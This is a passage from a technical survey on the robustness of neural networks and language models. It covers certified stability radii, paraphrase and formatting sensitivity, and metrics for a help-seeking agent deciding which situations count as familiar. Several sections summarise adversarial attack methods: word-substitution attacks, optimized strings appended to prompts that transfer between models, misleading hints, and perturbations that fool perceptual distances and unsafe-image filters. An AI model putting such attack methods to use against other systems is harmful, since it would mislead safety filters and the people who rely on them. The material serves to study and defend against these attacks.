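Certificates for single steps give a weaker guarantee over a long run. Suppose an attacker can alter every observation by up to a fixed radius. The policy's actions stay the same until it reaches an observation that isn't certified at that radius, and from then on the run can go differently. If 99% of observations are certified, independently of one another, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing only certified observations. At 81.7%, the best CIFAR-10 figure in the table, the chance is 13% after ten steps. Real observations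 in a run resemble one another, so the uncertified ones would probably cluster, but a longer run still has more opportunities to reach one.

Smoothing adds a statistical risk at each step. If every certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the upper bound on the total chance of an error reaches 100% after 1,000 steps. Lowering the chance to one in a billion per step keeps the total below 0.1% for a million steps, but reduces the maximum radius only from about 3.8s to 3.5s.

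Differences in the physical situation can also grow. If each step can magnify the gap between two runs by 10%, the gap can become almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. A proof that both runs stay within a fixed radius of each other must then start from a gap almost 14,000 times smaller than that radius.

Another kind of proof avoids this accumulation by showing that the policy never leaves a certain set of safe situations in one step. An agent that starts in the set then remains safe for any number of steps. In the competition's test of this property, each network combined the policy with a model of how the system moves. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. In a similar test of the stability of a small drone's controller, two tools settled all 80 cases.

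These proofs cover whole regions of situations, which is closer to what a safe agent needs than a small ball around one image. But the systems had only two to six coordinates, and each proof needs a model of how actions change the situation. The drone test used a second neural network as that model, so its proofs apply to that network and only indirectly to a real drone. The agent that asks for help starts without such a model.

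### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a network's label is stable, but not that it is correct. If the network is confidently wrong at an input, it is provably wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in tests by counting only inputs that the network labels correctly, but an agent in a new situation has no correct label to compare with.

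A certificate also covers only the changes that its norm allows. Moving a camera slightly can alter many pixels, which may take the image outside the ball. Another test in the competition covers such movements in indoor scenes. The best tools proved that the label was stable in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny. One example is a hundredth of a millimeter, which a vehicle traveling at one meter per second covers in ten microseconds.

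Stability also does not limit the true risk. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's network provably returns "drive on" for every input in a neighborhood, and some of those inputs show a person in the vehicle's path. The certificate then proves that the network will make a dangerous mistake on those inputs.

### The radius an agent would need

Suppose the default policy of the agent that asks for help is a network that agrees with the mentor at some record. For the network to propose the same action everywhere within the familiarity threshold τ of that record, its certified radius there must be at least τ. A radius that large would prevent an adversarial change near the record from causing extra questions. It would not reduce the Lτ limit on the risk from each mistake, because the mentor might act differently at a nearby point.

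With raw 224 by 224 images and a run of a million steps, the formula for τ gives almost exactly 1. The certified accuracies at that radius are 37% and 22.4%, so most records would have no adequate certificate. The certificates that existed would rarely be useful, since even an image one brightness step lighter would be 1.5 away and count as unfamiliar.

With a compact encoding of two coordinates, τ is 0.01, and verifiers can handle small networks with so few inputs. But a network that computes those coordinates from a camera image must itself be stable. If its Lipschitz constant is K, an image change of length r can move the encoding by at most Kr. If two images are 50 apart in pixel space but should be 1 apart in the encoding, K must be at least 0.02. Even if K is 0.02, the bound allows an image change of length 1.16 to move the encoding by 0.023, more than twice τ, and it guarantees a movement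 of at most τ only for image changes of length 0.5 or less.

A small K doesn't prevent the more dangerous error either, in which two very different situations receive nearly the same encoding. An encoder that returns the same two numbers for every image has K = 0, and it would make everything look familiar once the agent had records of each action. Rosca and colleagues describe a stronger condition, bi-Lipschitz continuity, which also sets a minimum distance between the encodings of different inputs. No continuous encoder that reduces 150,528 numbers to two can meet this condition for all images, because some different images must share an encoding. At best, the condition could hold among the images the agent actually meets, and proving that would require a precise description of those images.

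## Token changes that alter a language model's output

Certified radii for images measure changes to pixel values, which can be arbitrarily small. A language model instead reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Readers can see such a change, and it may reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable in the way that two images can be.

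### Three measures of closeness that disagree

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Embedding distance compares the lists of numbers that a network computes for words or sentences. Sameness of meaning depends on the judgment of a reader. Each pair of measures can disagree:

- **Edit distance and meaning.** Morris and colleagues take the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" replaces one word but changes the meaning. Badly misspelling "compare" and "summer's" takes more character edits but leaves the line readable.
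- **Embedding distance and meaning.** TextFooler, an attack program from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words only with others that have similar embeddings. It still turned a film review's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".
- **Edit distance and embedding distance.** "Ride" and "motorbike" are six character edits apart, but their embeddings were close enough to pass TextFooler's filter. "Ride" and "rice" are one edit apart and have little else in common.

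Sameness of meaning is usually the most relevant of the three, but a change that keeps the meaning can still change the correct answer. If the task is to tell modern English from older English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a change as meaning-preserving for a given task if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no information needed to find it.

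This criterion gives a way to define a stable neighborhood. Let N(x) be the set of prompts that ask for the same thing as x and have the same correct answer. A model has a stable neighborhood at x if

h(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in N(x).

For a language model, local generalization of decisions requires correct answers across N(x), a set of rewordings of the prompt x that replaces the ball around an input. *Position* (2026) describes a weaker requirement, paraphrase invariance, under which the answers to equivalent prompts must agree but need not be correct. N(x) has no radius, and nobody can list all its members, so researchers test a sample of them.

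### Rewordings

Current models often answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, even when their average accuracy hardly changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). They had GPT-4.1-mini write several rewordings of each question, then discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for sameness of meaning. Human reviewers judged 92 to 98% of about 1,250 pairs to ask exactly the same thing. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so it does not explain the differences between answers.

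They compared the verdict on each original question with the most common verdict across all its wordings. For GPT-4.1, the results were:

| Questions | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority of wordings | Original and majority differ | Any two wordings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
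| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, the original wording and the majority verdict across wordings gave almost the same accuracy because gains and losses nearly canceled, but the two verdicts differed for one question in seven. A verdict on a factual question can also be that the model declined to answer. Differences from the majority are better evidence than differences between any two wordings, since one faulty rewording can create a conflict but rarely changes a majority. Across all 13 models, the original and majority verdicts differed on up to 23% of questions. Within one family of models, larger size and step-by-step reasoning both made answers more consistent, but neither eliminated the inconsistency.

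Accuracy is much lower if a model has to solve a problem in every wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. With so many rewordings, a failure rate of about 4% on each would be enough to cause this drop if failures were independent.

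Some of those failures may be due to faulty rewordings, because another language model, not a person, checked that the rewordings kept the correct answer. In the paper's example, a rewording turns a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The paper prints only part of the rewording, and that part contains none of the measurements, so Phi-4's reply may have been correct.

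Typing errors can lower a language model's score more than paraphrases do. Romanou and colleagues applied several kinds of change to six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop from each kind. Typos, split words and similar changes lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. Paraphrases lowered them by 5.7 and 0.4 points. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these tests, so its scores understate what it can do. When Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from three of the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

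Wording still affects the output of the newest models, at least in open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), models had to describe a creature from another planet, and the average novelty score of GPT-6 Astra ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings. But the task has no correct answer, and the wordings are not quite equivalent. For example, one says that the creature "evolved" on its planet.

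Other studies found more stability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 prompts produced no reliable change in the average choices of four models, although changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) compared individual answers to questions about bird flu and found that both models kept the same central meaning across five reformulations of each question. Answers with similar meanings can still differ in an important detail, but this result suggests that instability depends a good deal on the subject.

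### Irrelevant text

Adding irrelevant text to a question leaves the correct answer unchanged, so it avoids most disputes about whether the edit changed the question's meaning. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put nonsense words before questions from four tests. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added words and 20 with them, using ten different passages of 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

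Scores on individual questions changed much more. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.2 points on the tenth of questions where the added words did the most harm. GPT-5.5 lost 10.0 points on its worst tenth. These figures exclude the loss expected from random variation between answers. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a noticeable effect.

Both models answered without reasoning. A low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, but more reasoning did not eliminate it. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so an agent could catch many of these errors by consulting a second model.

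Irrelevant text lowers accuracy more when it looks relevant. In *QMFOL* (2026), adding 20 unnecessary rules to logic problems reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 68.1% to 54.7% without reasoning, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% with a high level of reasoning. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, lost 26.4 points when the rules were added but only about one point when 600 tokens of neutral filler were added.

This weakness was more severe in earlier models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave grade-school mathematics problems one extra clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. Recent reasoning models lose much less accuracy, which makes that conclusion harder to defend as a general claim.

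### Formatting

Changes to a prompt's layout and punctuation can change a model's score even when the question stays the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarizes the best-known measurements, by Sclar and colleagues. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the best and worst formats reached 56 points on one task, but the median gap over 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

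Recent large models are much less sensitive to token changes. Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. The most harmful padding lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.5 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5.

A model's score can fall even when its answer to the question stays the same. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyzes 140,000 responses from four models that had to answer in various formats. Much of the difference in accuracy came from responses that the scoring program could not read. Such failures matter for an agent whose software has to read the model's output, but they are weak evidence that the format changed the model's decision.

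### Searching for the worst change

The tests above mostly sample changes without looking for harmful ones, but a search can do far more damage. TextFooler finds the words that most affect a classifier's score and replaces them until the label changes. Jin and colleagues used it on BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% after TextFooler replaced an average of 16.7% of the words, or about three words in a typical 20-word review.

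Many of the altered reviews changed in meaning, as the "motorbike" example suggests. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved meaning, and the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When they required closer embeddings and correct grammar, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated in *BERT is Robust!* that 96 to 99% of the substitution attacks they analyzed did not preserve meaning.

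Some genuine adversarial examples remain. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the movie changed the label from negative to positive. But the reported success rates of these attacks greatly overstate how often BERT fails on nearby texts with the same meaning.

Zou and colleagues (2023) used a search to find strings that look meaningless to people but can change a language model's behavior when appended to a prompt. The same string sometimes works on models other than those used to find it.

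In later experiments on harmless tasks, such changes transferred partially to newer models. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found additions to 574 mathematics problems that made DeepSeek V3 answer wrongly. The same additions appeared to make DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, answer 114 of the problems wrongly. After checking these by hand, the researchers judged that 60% kept the original meaning and that R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of those. This leaves about 55 genuine cases, or about one in ten of the 574.

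They then added each of three general-purpose sentences to 225 other problems. R1's original error rate was 1.5%, and it got 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the sentences. This is little evidence that the sentences had an effect, because three independent attempts at the original error rate would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of problems. The results for single sentences are more informative. A question suggesting a wrong answer doubled the error rate, advice about saving money multiplied it by 1.7, and a fact about cats made no difference.

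*Seirênes* (2026) reports that misleading hints developed against a four-billion-parameter model also misled GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program that learned to write paraphrases that cause errors by testing them on a small model, and the paraphrases also caused errors in larger models. The hints and paraphrases are readable text that misleads models partly through its meaning, so their success does not establish that meaningless strings transfer equally well between models.

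Random text is very unlikely to contain a string as effective as an optimized one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens. If one in 10^50 of these had a particular effect, random sampling would almost certainly never find one, but an optimized search would have 10^50 to find.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing a small share of the characters in an optimized string often stops it from working. Image changes that exploit a defect of a single network are similarly fragile, since small random crops and color changes mostly undo them. A misleading sentence should be harder to disrupt, because a few typos do not hide its meaning.

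### Proofs of stability for text

A Lipschitz constant requires a distance, and the usual one is for lists of real numbers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains how edit distance can replace it. Suppose each edit can reduce the top label's lead over the runner-up by at most K. The label then cannot change as long as

number of edits < lead / K.

The number of edits is always a whole number, so this guarantee covers no edited text unless the lead is greater than K. If lead / K is 0.9, for example, the corresponding formula for images still certifies a small ball around the original image, but the formula for text certifies only the original text.

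Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built convolutional classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 by dividing each layer's output by that layer's own constant. On AG-News, a set of short news items in four topics, the classifiers had a certified accuracy of 38.80% against any change to a single character and 13.93% against any two. The average item is 43 words long, so text with one or two changed characters is still very close to the original.

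Randomized smoothing can cover more edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives a guarantee for a classifier that votes over many copies of a text, each with some tokens randomly deleted. Suppose each token is deleted with a probability of 90%, and every copy of the original text receives the same label. If an attacker replaces six tokens, the chance that a copy has lost all six is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Such a copy could equally have come from the original text, so the original label still wins the vote. With seven replacements, the chance falls below half, to about 48%, and this argument no longer works.

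A classifier can often recognize an article's topic from a tenth of its words, but a model cannot solve a mathematics problem that way. This method therefore does not suit tasks where every word may matter.

Other certificates, such as the one in *S-GBT* (2026), cover word substitutions. None of these neighborhoods matches N(x). A paraphrase can change most of the words in a prompt, which puts it far outside a ball of six edits. The ball also contains texts with a different meaning. Inserting "not" leaves the topic of a news item unchanged, but it can reverse the correct response to an instruction, in which case a certificate that covers that edit would guarantee an error.

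### A Lipschitz condition for text

Local generalization of risk is a very weak assumption when distance is measured in edits. Any two different texts are at least one edit apart, and copying the mentor's action can never add more than 1 to the risk, so the assumption holds with L = 1 for any world and any mentor. This doesn't help the agent that asks for help. If its familiarity threshold τ is below 1, only exact repeats of old texts count as familiar. If τ is 1, the limit on the added risk of each mistake, Lτ, is also 1, which is already the most a mistake could add.

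A much smaller L would be useful, but changing a single word can alter the risk too much to allow it. Suppose the warehouse vehicle receives a written report of its situation. The mentor drives on after "the aisle is clear" and brakes after "the aisle is not clear". If driving on in the second case adds 0.3 to the risk, L must be at least 0.3, and the assumption then permits any risk after four edits. Dividing the distance by the length of the text doesn't help, because L must grow by the same factor.

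Edit distance is also a poor guide to when current models fail. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition mathematics problems, for example by reversing the word order or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to undo the change. The edit distances were very large, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with reasoning, handled the changes well. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Yet ten tokens of made-up words disturbed some of GPT-5.4's answers when it did not reason.

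A single-token change that flips a model's output is weak evidence of a failure to generalize locally, because the correct output may have changed too. Different outputs for paraphrases are direct evidence of such a failure. "The aisle is clear" and "nobody is in the aisle" call for the same action, so a consistent mentor's action after one report can be reused after the other with no added risk. If a model drives on after one report and brakes after the other, local generalization of decisions has failed, and a difference between the situations can't explain the failure. In the most carefully checked tests, such failures affected about 3% of grade-school mathematics problems for GPT-4.1 and 14% of difficult factual questions.

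An agent can benefit from the fact that two texts mean the same thing only if it can recognize that they do. The obvious way to check is with another language model, but that model's judgment may also depend on wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models acting as judges often reached different verdicts when only their instructions were reworded. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, since people rated the equivalence of those instructions at only 76 out of 100.

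## Which measure of similarity the assumption should use

For images, as for text, local generalization of risk means little until someone has chosen a distance. A poor choice, like an error in calculating distances, can lead the agent to ask for help unnecessarily or to act when it should have asked. The norms that researchers use for adversarial examples lead to both mistakes.

### Pixel norms

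Suppose a 224 by 224 image shows a black square, 100 pixels wide, on a white wall. The camera turns slightly, and the square moves one pixel to the right. One column of 100 pixels turns white and another turns black. With three color values per pixel, 600 values change between 0 and 1, which is an L2 distance of about 24.5. If the image instead shows vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the same movement changes every value. The L2 distance is then about 388, the largest possible for two images of this size.

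A smaller distance can separate images of different objects. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the new image was at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry gave a distance of 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible. If the threshold were loose enough for the shifted square to count as familiar, the pineapple image would count as familiar too.

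L-infinity is no better. The shifted square is at the maximum distance of 1 from the original, while much smaller changes can alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite one experiment in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images.

The second result weakens the earlier estimate that local generalization of risk holds on CIFAR-10 with L = 4.7, which was based on distances between photographs in the dataset. If a change of 25/255, or about 0.098, produces an image that needs a different label, L must be at least 10 once such images count as situations. An agent might rarely encounter them, but the gap between classes in a dataset can overstate the gap between classes among the images a camera might capture.

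### Excessive invariance

Training a network to be stable in a poorly chosen norm can make it ignore real differences. Suppose an image of a 3 is at distance r from the nearest image of another digit, and farther than r from some other image of the same 3. A network that is stable only up to r may misclassify the second 3, but extending the stability beyond r makes the network label the other digit a 3 as well.

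Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where networks can withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes, found the closest match, and changed the test digit to look more like it, altering each pixel by up to 0.4. Forty people then labeled the results. For 37% of the digits, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. When a member of the team edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, 88% received a new label by the same standard.

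The team then ran a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. It returned the original label for 96% of the program's digits, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label for images that now showed a different digit.

On the digits that people labeled differently after the program changed them, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the robust networks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* reports the same pattern. Even networks trained with a budget below 0.1, rather than 0.4, were more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than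 an ordinary one.

Ordinary training leads to a different kind of excessive invariance, which affects distances in a network's features. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that they could run backward. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, of which only 1,000 determine the label. They took those 1,000 numbers from one image and the rest from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a standard network.

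If an agent measured distance between these class scores, two images of different objects could have zero distance between them. Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using enough information to predict the label but not for using all of it. Adversarial training seems to help, even though it makes the final decisions too invariant. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that inputs with different true labels and nearly equal scores are hard to find for robust networks.

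### The predictor's metric and the oracle's

Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, build this kind of mismatch into their definition. They describe a classifier as a step that extracts features followed by a simple decision rule. They describe the oracle, meaning the source of the true labels, in the same way. The predictor's features come with a distance d₁ and the oracle's with a distance d₂. An input x′ is then an adversarial example to x if

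- d₂(x, x′) is below a small limit,
- the oracle gives x and x′ the same label, and
- the predictor gives them different labels.

Their main theorem is that a predictor whose decisions are stable under d₁ almost everywhere is robust if and only if inputs that are close under d₂ are always close under d₁. However accurate the predictor is, this condition fails if it uses even one feature that the oracle does not, such as the faint pattern from the warehouse lamps.

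A familiarity check depends more on the reverse condition, that situations close under the agent's distance must also be close in risk. The constant encoder described earlier meets the theorem's condition perfectly but fails this one.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of norm doesn't matter if the predictor and the oracle use the same features. This is true when neighborhoods can be as small as necessary, because any two norms differ by at most a constant factor. But between L2 and L-infinity on a 224 by 224 image, that factor is 388, which matters a great deal to an agent with a fixed threshold.

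The main obstacle to using this framework is that researchers usually cannot write down d₂, so most studies substitute a pixel norm. Some security applications do have an oracle. For example, running a PDF file in a virtual machine can show whether it is malicious, but this is slower than using a classifier. An agent would need a faithful simulator to check a risky action in the same way.

### Perceptual distances and learned features

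Perceptual distances try to approximate the human d₂. Two images are close under such a distance if people would judge them similar. DreamSim, one of the best known, passes each image through three networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, a network trained without labels) and joins their outputs into one list f(x). The distance is

d(x, x′) = 1 − cosine similarity of f(x) and f(x′),

which runs from 0 to 2. Its developers adjusted the networks to match human judgments. The distance is cheap to compute, since an agent can store the lists for its records and needs to run the networks only on the new image.

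Researchers test these distances by asking which of two images is more like a third, the reference. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked the reference image with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people on NIGHTS, a set of such comparisons:

| Network that supplies the distance | No attack | Under attack |
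|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| CLIP after adversarial training | 91.1% | 71.8% |
| DINO after adversarial training | 90.9% | 72.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so an attacker could reverse nearly every judgment of the ordinary networks. The adversarial training used no labels. It adjusted the new encoder φ to make

the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ_old(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

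small, which penalizes any movement of the encoding away from where the old encoder put the clean image. Unlike adversarial training for classification, this improved agreement with people even without an attack. But on BAPPS, a set of small image patches with various distortions, the robust CLIP network's agreement fell from 74.1% to 20.3% under attack. The robustness therefore depends on how fine the distinctions are.

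Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked DreamSim with images that looked identical to the originals but were as far from them in DreamSim distance as photographs of unrelated things. An agent would respond to such an image with an unnecessary question. They also report that LPIPS, an older perceptual distance, is vulnerable to a one-pixel shift, so a learned distance can share this weakness with pixel norms.

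With their own distance, LipSim, changing an image by an L2 length of r provably changes its distance from any other image by at most r, because the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and always outputs a vector of length 1. This bound takes almost no computation. But it doesn't constrain the distance for the shifted black square, where the L2 change is 24.5 and the largest possible LipSim distance is 2. Croce and colleagues add that LipSim agrees with people noticeably less often than other distances do on images that haven't been attacked.

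The proof also implies that two images that differ by r in pixels are at most r²/2 apart under LipSim, which is a problem when a small change in pixels matters. Suppose a distant person covers 50 pixels of the warehouse camera's image and differs from the background by 0.05 in each of the three color channels. The person changes the image by about 0.6, so the scenes with and without the person are at most 0.19 apart. With a threshold of 0.2, the occupied aisle would count as familiar if the empty aisle were on record.

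### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric ignores appearance. Two situations are close if every action leads to similar rewards and similar futures in both. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced these metrics in 2004. In a common form, the distance satisfies

D(x, x′) = the maximum over actions a of [ |r(x, a) − r(x′, a)| + γ W(x, x′, a) ].

Here r(x, a) is the expected reward, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later steps. W is the smallest average distance D that can be achieved by pairing the situations that can follow action a in x with those that can follow it in x′. Since D appears on both sides of the formula, the usual method is to start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle.

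If the reward is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, μ(x, a), then the safety of a fixed action differs by at most D between two situations. By the earlier argument, if the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalization of risk holds with L = 2. Two warehouse scenes that differ only in their lamps have distance zero. If a person in the vehicle's path raises the risk of driving on by 0.3, the scenes with and without the person are at least 0.3 apart.

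D is hard to compute. With 10,000 possible situations there are about 50 million pairs, and each round requires solving a matching problem for every pair and every action. More seriously, the calculation requires knowing what every action leads to, including the catastrophic ones. Since the agent that asks for help never observes a reward, it cannot estimate D from its own experience. A designer could train a network to estimate D from other data, but an attacker may be able to alter that estimate by changing a few pixels, as with any other learned function, even though this would not change the true D.

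For the guarantee on total reward, Plaut and colleagues compare futures by total variation distance, which is stricter than W. It is the largest difference in the probability of any event. In a deterministic world, two actions that lead to different next situations are at the maximum distance of 1, even if those situations are almost identical. Under W, they would be close.

### Whether a suitable encoding always exists

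Plaut and colleagues replied that, for X-ray spots whose risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would separate the two sides of the jump, and that nobody has to write this encoding down. Their reply is correct in principle, and if the mentor always picks the safest action, a suitable encoding exists in every world.

To construct it, describe each situation by the safety of each available action:

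e(x) = (μ(x, a₁), μ(x, a₂), …, μ(x, a_k)).

The safety of a fixed action is one of these coordinates, so it cannot change by more than the distance between two encodings. Local generalization of risk therefore holds with L = 2, and the dimension is only k, the number of actions. In the X-ray example, the two coordinates are the safety of a biopsy and the safety of sending the patient home. The encoding is (1, 1) for spots up to 3 mm and (1, 0.7) for larger ones. Spots of 3 and 3.1 mm are now 0.3 apart, and spots of 3.1 and 30 mm have the same encoding.

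An agent that could compute this encoding would not need a mentor, because the largest coordinate identifies the safest action. The construction even works for the earlier counterexample of a short hidden interval, where no algorithm can avoid catastrophe. Every situation outside the interval is encoded as (1, 0), and every situation inside it as (0, 1). An agent that could measure distances between encodings would notice the first time it entered the interval and ask the mentor. So whether a world is safe to learn in depends on whether the agent can compute distances in a suitable encoding, not just on whether one exists.

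Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance and one labeled example of each class, a classifier can label every input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

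The reply is less circular than this makes it look, because the agent doesn't need an aligned distance. It only needs *short* distances to indicate similar risk, since it can ask for help whenever the distance is long. People can sometimes establish this without knowing the right action. For example, a vehicle's stopping distance changes gradually with its speed, so an engineer can choose the vehicle's speed and its distance from the nearest person as coordinates before anyone has decided when it should brake. The circularity is a serious problem only where nobody understands what the danger depends on.

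L can be large even when the physical distance is well chosen. Plaut points out that smoothness assumptions work poorly for close calls, in which a harmless situation closely resembles an irreparable one. Suppose the chance of hitting a person rises from 0 to 1 as the vehicle's path shifts by 5 centimeters. L is then at least 20 per meter, and copying an action from a record 1 centimeter away could add 20 percentage points of risk.

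### Smoothness, dimension and computation

For the guarantee to be useful, the distance must be smooth for risk, have few dimensions, and be computable before the agent acts. Each candidate falls short somewhere:

| Distance | Smooth for risk? | Dimension | Computable before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, 224 by 224 | Only if different dangers always look different | 150,528 | Yes |
| CLIP features (ViT-B/32) | Not if a safe and a dangerous scene share an encoding | 512 | Yes, but open to attack |
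| Bisimulation metric | Yes, with L = 2 for the best mentor | Depends on the world | Only with a model of all outcomes |
| Safety of each action | Yes, with L = 2 for the best mentor | Number of actions | Only if the risks are known |
| Speed and distance to a person | Yes, if nothing else affects the danger | 2 | Yes, with reliable sensors |

These requirements conflict. Removing a coordinate lowers the dimension, but it may merge a safe situation with a dangerous one, and then no finite L is large enough. Adding coordinates to separate them makes almost every situation unfamiliar.

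CLIP encodings have far fewer dimensions than images, but 512 is still too many. For a run of a million steps, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.97 and routine questions on 98.7% of steps. If the encodings have length 1, any two images with a cosine similarity above 0.53 then count as familiar. Multiplying all distances by ten would make the same threshold ten times stricter, but would also multiply the limit on the number of questions by 10^512.

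Counting coordinates may overstate the problem. If the agent's situations vary in only about 20 directions, as the earlier estimate for natural images suggests, the threshold could be 0.52, with routine questions on 72% of steps. But these figures depend on every situation staying close to those directions, and adversarial changes can move a situation away from them.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

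An agent might avoid choosing a metric by using a standard detector of unfamiliar inputs. But Plaut asks whether such detectors in effect use a suitable metric, and that question is still open.

Croce and colleagues ran the test closest to the agent's own rule. They built a filter for "not safe for work" images that compares each new image with stored examples. Without an attack, the filter was more than 90% accurate with either CLIP or DreamSim as the distance. They then changed unsafe images by up to 8/255 per pixel to make them resemble safe ones. Accuracy fell below 40% with the ordinary distances, but stayed at 75% with their adversarially trained CLIP network. An agent would fail in the same way if it measured a dangerous scene as close to a recorded safe one. Each new record gives an attacker another target, so a long history does not necessarily make the agent safer.

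Detectors also behave inconsistently when nobody attacks them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares many detectors on networks of different designs. With convolutional networks, detectors that use the top class's lead over the other classes did best when the unfamiliar images resembled the training classes. Detectors that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar. With vision transformers, the best detectors mostly measured how much of an image's encoding lies outside the usual directions.

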